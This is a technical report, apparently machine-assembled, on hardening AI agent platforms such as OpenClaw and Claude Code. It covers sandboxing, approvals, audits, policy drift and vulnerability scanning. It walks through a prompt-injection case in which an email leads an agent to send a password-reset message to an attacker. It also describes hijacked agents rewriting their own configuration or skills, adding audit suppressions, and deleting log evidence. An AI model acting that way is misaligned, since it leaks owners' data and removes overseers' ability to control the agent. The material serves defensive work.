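A sandbox limits shell commands as well. The hardened baseline leaves OpenClaw's sandbox off, which is reasonable as long as the agent can't run commands. Once the operator allows commands, the baseline should set `sandbox.mode: "all"`. The alternative, `"non-main"`, leaves the main session on the host. In a personal deployment, that is usually the owner's session, and it may well be the one that reads web pages and the owner's mail.

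OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists settings that run the container as an ordinary user without special kernel privileges. `workspaceAccess` sets the container's access to the agent's workspace to none (the default), read-only, or read and write. Operators can mount other folders, but OpenClaw blocks some dangerous ones, such as `/etc`, `.ssh` and the directories that hold Docker's control socket. An agent that could write to that socket could start a privileged container and take over the host. Sandboxing makes work less convenient because programs and files on the host are missing inside the container. The baseline also contains `elevated: { enabled: false }`, which disables OpenClaw's built-in way of running a command outside the sandbox.

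Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why file limits and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out the SSH keys it has read if it has no network limits, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if it has no file limits. OpenClaw's containers default to `network: "none"`, the strictest egress value, while `"bridge"` gives the container outbound access.

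Docker's sandboxes use a proxy that allows connections only to approved destinations. This helps less if anyone can open an account on an approved site. For example, an agent could upload private code to an attacker's repository on an approved code-hosting service.

Egress limits mostly get in the way of installing software. Codex also starts without network access, and course slides from UT Austin warn students that installs fail until they turn it on. An operator can avoid this by building the necessary packages into the container image. A closed network still leaves one way out, because the gateway sends the chat messages from outside the container. An agent with no internet access in its sandbox may therefore still be able to send a file's contents over WhatsApp.

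### Approvals and approval fatigue

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for shell commands. `deny` blocks everything, `allowlist` runs only listed commands, `ask` prompts for unlisted ones, `auto` sends them to an automated reviewer, and `full` runs everything. On the gateway's machine, the default is `full` without prompts. The hardened baseline uses an older pair of settings, `security: "deny"` and `ask: "always"`. The `ask` setting has no effect while `security` blocks every command. But if an operator later changes only `security` to `"allowlist"`, each listed command will still need approval.

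Approval is useful only if the command that runs is the one the person saw. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact arguments, folder and program, and cancels the run if the program changes after approval. If nobody is available to answer, it blocks the command by default. An allowlist entry for Python also permits `python -c` followed by any code the model writes, unless the operator turns on `strictInlineEval`, which sends such commands for review.

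Some actions besides commands also need approval. OpenAI would require it for production changes, movements of sensitive data, and material payments or other external actions. It wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A reviewer can't judge a request to "use the email tool" without knowing, for example, that it would send the customer list to an outside address.

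People who see too many approval prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts which users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Coding agents are especially likely to cause approval fatigue because fixing one bug can take dozens of harmless searches and test runs, and a dangerous command among them looks much like the rest.

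Anthropic tries to reduce permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, by giving the agent more freedom inside a sandbox. Anthropic says that in auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, but a command that needs an unapproved network address goes back to the normal permission process. Anthropic reports "drastically fewer" prompts as a result, and Inventive HQ's *How to Manage Permissions and Sandboxing in Claude Code* puts the reduction in the company's internal use at 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether fewer attacks succeeded.

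The argument is convincing where the sandbox contains the damage. If an agent tests a copy of a repository without network access, asking permission for every test adds very little protection. The argument doesn't apply to sending an email through a connected account, because the effect is outside the sandbox. Actions like this still need a prompt, and people are more likely to read it if they haven't clicked through fifty others.

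OpenClaw's `auto` mode also reduces prompts. Its reviewing model can allow an unlisted command once, refuse it or refer it to a person. But the model is a probabilistic control too, and OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

### Logs and resource limits

Operators need logs to tell whether an attempted attack succeeded. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, which agent carried it out, the action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed. Keeping complete transcripts where anyone on the machine can read them is unsafe, since tool results may contain passwords.

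A sensible baseline on OpenClaw is to redact tool output (`logging.redactSensitive: "tools"`), restrict the log files to their owner, and send a copy to a system the agent can't change, so that it can't delete the evidence the way the firewall agent did. The main drawbacks are storage use and reduced privacy. OpenAI suggests keeping references and decisions where possible and leaving out private content.

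Without resource limits, an agent stuck in a loop can tie up the machine or run up a large bill, and an attacker could write text that starts such a loop. OpenClaw's sample sandbox configuration limits a container to 1 GB of memory, one processor and 256 processes. These limits should keep a runaway script from taking down the gateway, though a large software build may need higher ones. They don't limit the cost of model calls, because the gateway makes those calls. To control that cost, the operator needs a spending cap with the model provider and limits on running time and sub-agents.

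### Reopening the baseline for a coding task

If the operator now wants an agent to fix bugs in one repository, creating a second agent is safer than loosening the restrictions on the one that answers chat messages. A global denial applies to every agent, so the operator has to move the denials of command and file tools from the global list to the chat agent's own list. The table shows the other changes.

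| Setting | Hardened baseline | Coding agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Loopback and token | No change | Editing code requires no outside connection to the gateway |
| Senders | Pairing, mentions, separate sessions | No chat channel | The developer can work on the local machine |
| Tool profile | `messaging` | `coding` | Adds file and command tools |
| Denied tools | Automation, commands, files, sub-agents, messages to other sessions | Allow commands and files; also deny web tools | Web pages would bring in more untrusted text |
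| `workspaceOnly` | `true` | No change | The workspace is the repository |
| Commands | Denied | Allowed in the sandbox | The agent has to run tests |
| `elevated` | Off | No change | Commands should stay in the sandbox |
| Other agents' sessions | Closed | No change | The task doesn't require them |
| Sandbox | Not set, so off | `all`, with a writable workspace | Commands now need isolation |
| Container network | Not set, so `none` | No change | The image already contains the packages |

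If the operator leaves `tools.exec.host` on its automatic value, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's machine whenever the sandbox is off. Someone who turns off the sandbox to solve an unrelated problem could easily move every command onto that machine without noticing. If `tools.exec.host` is set to `"sandbox"`, the commands fail instead.

A command allowlist adds limited protection here because a test command runs whatever code is in the repository, and the agent can edit that code. Most of the protection therefore comes from the sandbox, and approving each test wouldn't add much. Without a network connection, the agent can't upload its changes, so the developer reviews them and uploads them by hand. This is less convenient, but it prevents the agent from changing the shared code directly.

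### A centrally managed coding agent

The OpenClaw baseline suits someone who is both operator and user. But at a company whose developers use Claude Code, a developer in a hurry may want looser settings than the company does. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes how an administrator can write one policy in a web console, which each developer's copy of Claude Code fetches at sign-in. The sample policy denies certain actions and prevents users from bypassing permission checks. Another setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code apply only the company's permission rules.

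According to Anthropic, administrators can also turn on sandboxing, restrict MCP servers and plugin sources, and control which hooks (scripts that start automatically at certain points) run. A company can deliver the policy through its device management software instead. By default, though, Anthropic says that Claude Code uses only one policy source and ignores the rest. If an administrator puts the network rules in one source and the tool rules in another, only one set may take effect.

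The sandbox uses operating system features, so its limits also apply to any scripts that a command starts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* describes how the sandbox blocks changes to files outside the current project and sends network traffic through a proxy. The agent can still read files outside the project, so the proxy is important for protecting keys stored elsewhere on the laptop. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs without it by default. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code stop instead, so a company that relies on the sandbox should include this setting in the policy.

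The sandbox has the same limits when a company enforces it centrally. Anthropic warns that it restricts only shell commands, while Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the developer's machine. An MCP server with a database password has the same access whether the sandbox is on or off. To restrict everything, the company has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. OpenClaw's hardened baseline starts the agent with much less access, but Claude Code is better at keeping hundreds of users on the same settings.

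### Dangerous combinations

Even the hardened chat agent can acquire the lethal trifecta while each of its settings still passes. If its operator connects an MCP server that reads a mailbox, which the messaging profile allows without any other change, the agent can send data from that mailbox out through the `message` tool. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent use this tool across conversations and chat services.

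An attacker emails an instruction to find the latest password reset message and send its text to a WhatsApp conversation that the attacker can read. If the model follows the instruction, the mail server supplies the text and the gateway sends it. The loopback setting and token don't help, because the attacker never connects to the gateway. Pairing doesn't help either, because the agent reads the instruction when the owner asks it to check for new mail. The attack uses no files or shell commands, and a sandbox without network access can't stop a message that the gateway sends.

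The `crossContext` settings in OpenClaw can block this path by confining the `message` tool to the current conversation, so the stolen text would reach only the owner. The owner can then no longer ask the agent to tell a colleague that they are running late. The operator should repeat the attempt with the profile's other sending tools, such as `conversations_send`, because one unrestricted tool is enough to leak the text. The mail server's token should also be read-only, or the attacker could ask the agent to email the text instead.

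The Frontier Model Forum suggests other changes for email agents, each of which removes one part of the trifecta. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, see less of the inbox, or send only to approved recipients. Restricting senders seems the weakest option, since a trusted colleague may forward a hostile message. Limiting the inbox works well if the sensitive mail is in a separate folder. Restricting recipients is the easiest to test, as long as the agent has no other way to send data out.

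OpenClaw also suggests a separate reader agent, without tools, that summarises untrusted text for the main agent. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the summary can still include the attacker's instruction. CaMeL, a stricter design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, converts the user's request into a program in a restricted language, and an interpreter records where each piece of data came from. A policy could then allow a recipient the user named but refuse an address taken from an email. Someone has to write those policies, and the design probably suits tasks with predictable steps better than open-ended ones.

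Two settings can also undermine each other. OpenAI warns about a shell with unrestricted outbound network access, since banning the email tool achieves little if the agent can send the same text with a shell command. Under OpenClaw's default access to transcripts, a stranger's message to a public agent could reach a personal agent that shares its gateway and runs commands on the host. The hardened session limits prevent this. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* also lists a check for chat rooms open to anyone combined with tools that can run outside the sandbox.

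### Enforcement outside the model

These settings are still needed when a prompt tells the agent never to reveal private data. OpenClaw calls such prompts soft guidance, and the model reads them along with the attacker's text. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's own rules block both changes, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge it, so the harmful change doesn't reach production even if the model follows the instructions.

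These controls work only if the agent can't rewrite them. In an earlier version of OpenClaw, the agent's `gateway` tool could change the configuration, which led to the flaw that OSV records. The current tool can read the configuration and start updates but can't write settings.

An agent can still request a change through another tool, `openclaw`. In a session with full access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking anyone, so an injected instruction might trigger a change this way. The hardened baseline prevents this by denying `group:automation`, which contains both tools. An operator who later wants scheduled jobs should replace the group denial with separate denials of `gateway`, `openclaw` and `plugins`.

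The configuration is also an ordinary file on the gateway's machine. An agent that runs commands there under the same user account could probably edit it, regardless of the tool policy. This is a strong reason to run commands in a sandbox that has no access to OpenClaw's folder. Skills need the same protection because they can be stored in the agent's workspace, and OpenClaw loads a changed skill at the next turn. A hijacked coding agent could therefore write itself an instruction that remains after the text that hijacked it is gone, unless its skills are in a folder it can't change.

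Operators can also make the limits harder for the agent to change. OpenClaw's `gatewayPolicy` setting lists the exact tools and actions that the model may use. It rejects wildcards, and changing it requires restarting the gateway. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* describes NemoClaw, which places OpenClaw in a sandbox that uses Linux kernel features to restrict its network access and file writes. An agent that rewrote OpenClaw's configuration would still face those restrictions, provided that it couldn't change NemoClaw's policy file.

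## Agent inventories and configuration checks

The baselines compared earlier all require an inventory of agents. But software inventories mostly rely on installation records, and an agent may not have an installation record. Familusi and colleagues point out that a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting marks) can be documentation in one folder and a skill in another, so its function can't be determined from its name or type. In many products, copying the file into the skills folder is enough to make the skill available. Because no installer runs, the security checks a company attaches to installation don't run either.

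### Discovery at rest

Discovery at rest is a search of stored files and settings, whether or not an agent is running. The search tool has to know where each product looks for its files. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the usual locations of MCP server declarations, such as `~/.claude.json` for Claude Code, `~/.codex/config.toml` for Codex and `~/.cursor/mcp.json` for the code editor Cursor, all in the user's home folder. Many products also read a file inside a code repository, such as `.mcp.json`, so an organisation has to search its repositories too. Canale and Soulis's scanner skips these repository files. The discovery module in Microsoft's agent governance toolkit covers repositories, configuration files and running processes.

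Organisations may have a lot to inventory. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The same vendor estimates that security teams are aware of roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. That estimate comes from customers of its discovery product, so it may not hold elsewhere.

Home-made agents are much harder to find than commercial ones. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by Claude Code with those left by a short Python script that called a model and ran commands. Claude Code left traces in all six places they examined: program files, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration and usage history. The script left only a network connection and the command shell it had started, and both disappear when it stops. Microsoft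 Defender can discover agents on a company's computers, but according to Canale and Soulis it works from a list of known products, which wouldn't include this script.

### Observation at run time

A running agent keeps a connection to a remote service and starts commands. Many ordinary developer tools do the same, including `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages and runs their installation scripts. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but only one queries a language model. A detector that relies only on behaviour must therefore flag both twins or neither.

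Canale and Soulis compared their program, Agent Detector, with two simple rules based on processes and connections. They ran the test five times on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads ran the agents' scripts against services such as a package index. Both rules flagged all three. Agent Detector, which also checks whether the connection goes to a known model service, flagged none of them and found each of the 12 agents in most runs.

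The test was easier than real use, because most of the synthetic agents kept their connection and shell open throughout. Canale and Soulis also corrected the program after it failed on five of the test cases, so its results on those five are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. An agent that connected only now and then showed up in about one scan in three. If it connected at that rate all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch it with probability $1-(2/3)^8 \approx 0.96$. But an hourly scan has less than a 1% chance of coinciding with a script that runs for 30 seconds a day. Continuous logging of processes and connections should catch such scripts more often, though Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

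Organisations also need to observe known agents at run time. A user can connect a new model, MCP server or data source during a session without installing anything, so last week's file search may no longer show what the agent can do. Familusi and colleagues recommend linking each run to a known agent and to the person or service that started it, then recording the models, tools, data and sub-agents the run used.

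### Reconciliation with a register

A list of discovered agents doesn't show who is responsible for them. Familusi and colleagues propose that business units register their own agents, while the security team decides which agents need an entry and what it must contain. Each entry has a stable identifier, a purpose, a business owner, a technical owner, a risk class and an approval status. A second register lists components such as skills and MCP servers with their source and version, and a map links each component to the agents that use it. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the security team can look up every agent that uses it.

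Reconciliation compares the register with what the searches found. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that does this with traces, the records that AI systems send to monitoring services. When a trace comes from a system that isn't in the register, the program creates an entry marked "pending review" and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier. It also records every search, even those that find nothing new, so an auditor can confirm that the searches ran. This method would probably miss the Python script, which nobody configured to send traces.

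An inventory entry with no matching agent also needs attention. Someone may have retired the agent without revoking its credentials, or it may run somewhere the search doesn't reach, such as a Linux environment inside a Windows laptop. An unregistered agent most likely belongs to the person running it. Agent Detector shows that person a notice listing the unapproved tools and records when they acknowledge it. It doesn't block anything, partly because Canale and Soulis think blocking without visibility pushes people towards less visible tools.

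### One run of OpenClaw's security audit

Once an organisation has found an agent platform, it can check the configuration. Suppose a gateway runs the hardened chat agent and the separate coding agent described earlier, and its operator has made some changes over a few months. The operator opened WhatsApp groups to everyone, allowed the automation tools to get reminders, and installed a plugin without pinning its version. While tracing a fault, they turned off the coding agent's sandbox but left its container settings in place. They also restored the configuration file from a backup, and now every account on the machine can read it.

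The operator runs `openclaw security audit`. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the plain command reads the configuration and file system without changing anything or loading the code of installed plugins. With `--deep`, it also tries to contact the running gateway, runs any security checks that plugins supply, and scans plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns.

Each finding has an identifier called a `checkId`, a severity (info, warn or critical), a title and details of what the audit found. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists each identifier with the reason for the check, the setting to change and whether an automatic repair exists. Severity can depend on other settings. For example, a web interface without authentication is a warning on a private gateway but can be critical on one that other machines can reach.

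The plain audit should report at least the five findings in this table. The last column shows what happens if the operator then runs the audit with `--fix`.

| Finding | Severity | Effect of `--fix` |
|---|---|---|
| `fs.config.perms_world_readable` | Critical | Only the owner can read the file |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_control_plane_tools` | Critical | Groups accept only listed senders; the tools stay allowed |
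| `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | Warn | None |
| `tools.exec.host_sandbox_no_sandbox_agents` | Warn | None |
| `plugins.installs_unpinned_npm_specs` | Warn | None |

The automatic fix is deliberately narrow. It tightens file permissions and changes open group policies to allowlists, but it doesn't disable tools, change the gateway's network exposure, remove plugins, or replace passwords or tokens. The configuration file may contain these credentials. Tightening its permissions doesn't help if another user has already copied a token, so the operator should replace any token that was in the file.

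The fix also leaves the sandbox off. `tools.exec.host` is set to `"sandbox"`, so the coding agent's commands fail until someone turns the sandbox back on. The danger is that someone changes that setting to clear the warning instead.

### Failing a build

A team that keeps its configuration in a repository can run the audit automatically and reject a change that introduces a critical finding. The script shouldn't rely on the audit's exit status, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The only failing status that OpenClaw documents for the audit is for a repair that goes wrong, so a run with critical findings might still count as a success. It is safer to read the findings themselves:

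```bash
openclaw security audit --json |
  jq -e '[.findings[] | select(.severity == "critical")] | length == 0'
```

Here `jq`, a common tool for processing JSON data, returns a failing status if there are any critical findings, and the build stops.

OpenClaw's *Lint and post-upgrade modes* describes a separate health check, `openclaw doctor --lint`, with more useful exit codes. It returns 0 if there are no findings at or above a chosen severity, 1 if there are some, and 2 if the checks couldn't be completed. It also prints only findings at or above that severity, so a team that sets it to `error` can get an empty report and a passing build while warnings remain. The similar command `openclaw doctor --json` returns 0 whenever it produces a report, even if the report lists problems.

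### Gaps in the audit

The audit's deep scan checks at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. If it reaches a limit, it gives a warning ending in `scan_truncated`, which means some files remain unchecked. The audit also checks the version of Node.js, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, but only for the copy running the audit. The gateway may be using an older version.

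Operators can also create gaps by suppressing findings they have decided to accept, which removes them from the main list. OpenClaw still includes these findings in a separate part of the JSON output and adds a notice, which can't be suppressed, that suppressions are active. This is a reasonable way to handle exceptions, but an agent that can run commands on the gateway's machine might be able to add a suppression, so reviewers should read the suppressed findings too.

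The audit also covers little of the access the agent gets from outside OpenClaw. The catalogue, which isn't exhaustive, has no check for whether a mail server's token is read-only. Its checks for public chat rooms combined with powerful tools wouldn't catch the password-reset theft described earlier, which needs no public room. An operator could therefore connect a mailbox and still get an audit with no findings.

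### Drift between two runs

In OpenClaw, "drift" sometimes means settings that contradict each other, such as container limits on an agent whose sandbox is off. One run of a configuration check is enough to find those contradictions. To find drift from an approved configuration, the operator needs a record of what was approved.

The simplest record is the JSON output of an earlier audit. Comparing it with the output of a later audit shows which findings are new and which have disappeared. The comparison should include each finding's details as well as its `checkId`, because several findings can share a `checkId`. If the operator in the example saved a clean audit after setting up the two agents, all five findings are new.

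But a new finding doesn't always mean that the configuration changed. The critical finding about open groups and automation tools is in the December 2026 catalogue but not in the one that OpenClaw published in May, so an operator who upgraded between the two runs could see it for the first time with the same settings. An upgrade can also remove findings, such as `logging.redact_off`, a warning about secrets in logs that is in the May catalogue but not the December one. It therefore helps to record OpenClaw's version with each result and to run the audit just before and after an upgrade.

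Comparing findings also misses any change that breaks no rule. For example, if someone connects another MCP server, the audit may report nothing new. OpenClaw's *Policy* describes an optional plugin for this problem, which compares the current settings with requirements the operator writes in `policy.jsonc`.

OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* explains how the plugin uses hashes to detect later changes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each check records the settings it examined, which OpenClaw calls evidence, and calculates separate hashes for the policy file, the evidence and the findings. It also calculates an attestation hash, which covers all three and whether the check was clean. The attestation hash doesn't include the time of the check, so two checks of an unchanged system produce the same attestation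 hash.

Suppose that the policy bans one particular MCP server, and on Wednesday someone connects a different one that reads mail. With shortened, made-up hashes, the checks on Monday and Thursday might look like this:

| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | `docs` | `docs`, `mail` |
| Rules broken | None | None |
| Policy hash | `41c8` | `41c8` |
| Evidence hash | `9be2` | `d07a` |
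| Attestation hash | `6f13` | `a85c` |

If the operator accepted Monday's state, `openclaw policy watch` reports on Thursday that the current evidence no longer matches it. The policy hash is unchanged, so the rules are the same and the settings must have changed. The hash doesn't show which setting changed, so the operator should keep Monday's evidence for comparison. They then either remove the mail server or approve it and record the new hash.

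A list of approved servers in the policy would give a more direct answer. OpenClaw's *Policy findings, repair, and exit codes* shows that a finding can name both the setting at fault and the rule it breaks, here the `mail` server and the rule that lists approved servers. A company can also check that no team has weakened the rules by running `openclaw policy compare`. OpenClaw's *Run and configure policy checks* explains that this command tests whether a team's policy file is at least as strict as the company's. It compares only the two files and does not check the running system.

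The evidence covers only the settings that the policy checks use and leaves out each agent's stored credentials. By default, the policy file is in the agent's workspace and the accepted hashes are in OpenClaw's configuration. An agent that could edit both could weaken a setting and then record the new state as approved. To prevent this, the operator can keep a copy of the accepted hashes in a build system that the agent can't reach.

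### Configuration flaws in 3,171 public repositories

The largest set of measurements so far comes from the software company Red Hat. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned public GitHub repositories that contain settings for AI coding agents. They found 9,295 candidates through GitHub's topic labels, mentions of configuration files, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They removed 3,065 with no agent component, 1,633 with only instruction files and 1,322 with too little else to study. Removing duplicates and failed scans left 3,171 repositories.

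Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP declarations. The other 511 were collections of at least five skills. The scanner, harness-eval, read each repository at a fixed commit (a saved version) in September 2026. The table shows the six kinds of finding that Kapner and colleagues kept, with the three security exposures first. The third column counts only setups that contain the relevant component, because a setup without MCP servers, for example, can't have an unpinned server.

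| Finding | All setups | Setups with the component | Skill collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned MCP package | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% | 0 |
| Broad approval to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% | 0 |
| Skill that pre-approves tools broadly | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% | 19 (3.7%) |
| Sub-agent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 2.8% | 0 |
| Skill without its header | 60 (2.3%) | 3.0% | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0.2% | 0 |
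| Any security exposure | 409 (15.4%) | | 19 (3.7%) |
| Any of the six | 475 (17.9%) | | 35 (6.8%) |

A typical unpinned declaration is `npx -y @scope/server`, which downloads and runs a package without specifying a version. Two people who install the same setup a month apart may run different code. The maintainer can fix this by adding a version number, although the package's own dependencies may also need a lockfile to pin their versions.

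A broad approval such as `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program without asking. When a skill grants one, Claude Code applies it only until the user's next message, and rules that deny a command or require a prompt still apply. A sub-agent without a description is mainly a reliability problem, because Claude Code skips it.

Collections had zeros for the first two findings because, by definition, they contain no MCP declarations or settings files. Only one security exposure was possible in both groups, and its rates were almost the same, at 3.8% and 3.7%.

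These percentages describe the sample and shouldn't be applied to all agent deployments. The search favoured repositories whose owners advertise them, and private company configurations may be better or worse. Kapner and colleagues didn't weight repositories by number of users, and large repositories have more chances to contain at least one flaw. They give no confidence intervals because the sample isn't random. They also didn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

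Copying also makes the repositories less independent than they seem. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a separate study of public agent configurations, found that 10.1% of configuration paths had exact duplicates in other repositories, even after adjusting for GitHub forks. About three quarters of the duplicate pairs were split between different organisations. One careless declaration can therefore spread to many projects, and it may stay there, because 58% of the configuration files never changed after their first commit.

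### Misleading warnings

Harness-eval's raw output flagged 678 setups (25.5%), but the final count was 475 (17.9%). Of the 203 setups removed, 175 dropped out because Kapner and colleagues reduced the 31 candidate rules to six. They kept a rule only if it had at least 50 findings that a second program could confirm or refute, the two programs agreed on at least 97% of those findings, and a review accepted at least 80% of the repositories flagged. Some warnings from the discarded rules may well have been correct, so the 203 were not necessarily all false alarms.

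Many of the discarded rules depend on what the author intended. One rule compares the MCP declarations for different coding assistants in the same repository. It flagged 22 repositories, but only 8 were accepted in review, since an author may have good reasons to give two assistants different tools. Another rule, outside the 31 candidates, looks for references to missing files. It flagged a third of all setups, but an automated classification of 112 of its alerts found that 42 concerned files the agent was supposed to create.

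Correcting two of the six rules, those on broad approvals in settings files and in skills, removed another 15 setups. The scanner had treated blanket approval of `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run anything, because `find` has an `-exec` option that starts other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, this approval doesn't cover `-exec` or `-delete`, so the user still gets a prompt for those options. The mistake had produced 62 false findings.

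The second program, which Kapner and colleagues wrote to recheck the scanner's findings, had the same error and confirmed 8,435 of 8,549. The team had written both programs from the same definitions, so the second could catch coding errors but not a shared misunderstanding of Claude Code. The team found the error by reading the documentation.

Kapner and colleagues excluded the last 13 setups after considering context, such as whether a flagged file was only a template. A language model judged the disputed cases, and one of the researchers later reviewed the results by hand. The model and the researcher agreed on 70.7% of these cases, which is only slightly better than chance ($\kappa = 0.23$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The disagreement hardly affects the total, which would be 18.3% if every disputed case were accepted and 17.8% if all were rejected. But it suggests that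 a team shouldn't let a model close ambiguous findings without human review.

### Three levels of evidence

Kapner and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse in a warning. The first is that a declaration exists, such as a blanket approval of `find` in a settings file. The second is that the client, the program that reads the file, interprets the declaration in a certain way. The third is that an actual deployment uses the declaration, so that an agent runs a command without asking.

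A configuration scan can establish the first claim very reliably, because anyone can open the same file at the same commit and look for the line.

The second claim depends on the client and its version. A project's settings file used to be able to turn on Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, but Claude Code has ignored the setting there since version 2.1.257. The same line could be a serious problem on a laptop with an older version and have no effect on one with a newer version. A scanner can support the second claim only if its rules specify which client and version they apply to, and someone has tested them against that version. OpenClaw's audit has an advantage because the platform's own developers maintain its checks.

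A file scan can't establish the third claim, because the deployment may never load the file, a company policy may override it, or a sandbox may make the approval harmless. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure any of this, so their 15.4% is the share of setups with a declaration worth reviewing, not the share that an attacker could exploit.

A configuration check can also make the opposite error and miss an unsafe run, because a run may not use the saved settings. OpenClaw's `openclaw agent exec` command uses its own settings for each run, which turn the sandbox off and allow commands on the gateway's machine. An operator could check the saved configuration, correctly find that the sandbox is on for every agent, and still have a scheduled job that runs without one.

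Testing the third claim requires observing the system as it runs. For a broad approval, a tester can ask the agent to run a harmless command that the approval covers and see whether a prompt appears. For an unpinned package, they can look up the installed version. For a sandbox, they can start the agent with the same command that starts the real job and have it try to read a dummy file outside the sandbox. The deep audit does a little of this when it contacts the live gateway, but that shows only how the gateway responds, not what an agent can do through it.

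## Scanning platform software for known vulnerabilities

A gateway can pass every configuration check and still run code with a published flaw. OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). That is too many to check by hand against every installation. A vulnerability scanner can do it, but must first identify the product and the version that is running. This is hard with agent platforms because they are new and have unusual version numbers. OpenClaw also had three names in one week.

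### From a network address to a finding

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The scanner divides an agent system into four layers and checks each with the cheapest method that produces adequate evidence. Fixed rules are enough to find known flaws in servers and platforms, because the scanner only has to recognise a response and match a version number. For the other layers, it uses a language model to audit the code of MCP servers and skills, tests running agents through dialogue, and runs a library of attack prompts to measure how often they succeed against the model itself. Using a language model for the first layer too would be slower and more expensive, and it might give a different answer each time.

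The infrastructure module, which handles that first layer, has 107 rules for identifying products and 1,443 for vulnerabilities, across 75 AI components. Yang and colleagues point out that these counts measure the module's scope, not its accuracy.

A scan starts from a list of addresses. The module can first run nmap, a widely used port scanner, to find open services on ports that AI software tends to use. It then requests several web paths from each service and compares the responses with its identification rules. A rule can examine the page text (`body`), the response headers (`header`), a hash of the small icon that browsers show in a tab (`icon`) or a hash of the whole response (`hash`). The operator `=` means "contains", `==` means "equals exactly", `!=` means "doesn't contain" and `~=` matches a pattern. This rule identifies Dify, a platform for building agents:

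```text
body="<title>Dify</title>" || icon="97378986"
```

The two bars mean "or", so the icon still identifies Dify if someone has changed the page title. A login page in front of Dify would probably hide both.

Once the module knows the product, it sends another request and extracts the version from the response. Some products don't state their version anywhere obvious. For MLflow, which tracks machine learning experiments, the module has to load the landing page, find the address of a JavaScript file, download that file and search it for the version. OpenClaw's control panel, the web page from which its owner manages the gateway, can also reveal the version through its files. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) explains that each release gives its JavaScript and style files new names, so a scanner with a list of these names can recognise the release without logging in.

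The module then compares the version with the range in each vulnerability rule, such as `version < "0.8.0"`. Its output lists the products, versions and matching advisories, with a severity and a suggested repair for each. Yang and colleagues sort the findings into three grades by strength of evidence:

- A *verified* finding means that the module has observed the exposure itself. For example, it requests `/.cursor/mcp.json`, the Cursor settings file mentioned earlier, and reports a finding only if the server returns well-formed JSON.
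- A *version-based* finding means that the version falls within an advisory's range. Of the 1,443 vulnerability rules, 1,356 work this way.
- An *inferred* finding rests on the product's identity alone. The other 87 rules have no version condition, in some cases because the flaw affects every version.

If the module identifies a product but can't read its version, it reports every advisory for that product. Yang and colleagues chose this to avoid missing a relevant one. The choice makes sense for a first search, but if a gateway hides its version, the report could list many flaws that the owner repaired months ago. The module also calculates an overall security score by deducting points according to severity. An operator should look at the grades before the score, because a severe finding may be only an inference.

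### Version comparisons that go wrong

Most findings are based on version numbers, so their accuracy depends on sorting versions correctly. Suppose a gateway runs OpenClaw 2026.1.5, and an advisory covers every version before 2026.1.29. A naive scanner compares versions as text, one character at a time. The first difference comes after `2026.1.`, where it compares `5` with `2`. Since 5 is larger, the scanner places 2026.1.5 after 2026.1.29 and wrongly reports that the gateway is unaffected. Comparing the last parts as whole numbers correctly shows that the gateway is affected, because $5 < 29$.

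The build numbers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, cause the same error. Sorted as text, b10000 comes before b7824. AI-Infra-Guard avoids this by removing the letter and comparing the numbers.

Many scanners follow semantic versioning, a convention that compares each part of a version as a number and treats a suffix after a hyphen as a sign of a prerelease. It therefore ranks 2026.9.6-beta.1 as older than 2026.9.6, which is correct for OpenClaw. But under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, 2026.9.6-1 is a correction that comes after 2026.9.6, and semantic versioning ranks it as older too. The table shows the resulting errors. Of its ranges, only the one that ends at 2026.1.29 comes from a real advisory.

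| Installed version | Affected versions | Sorting method | Scanner's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.5 | Before 2026.1.29 | Text | Unaffected | Affected |
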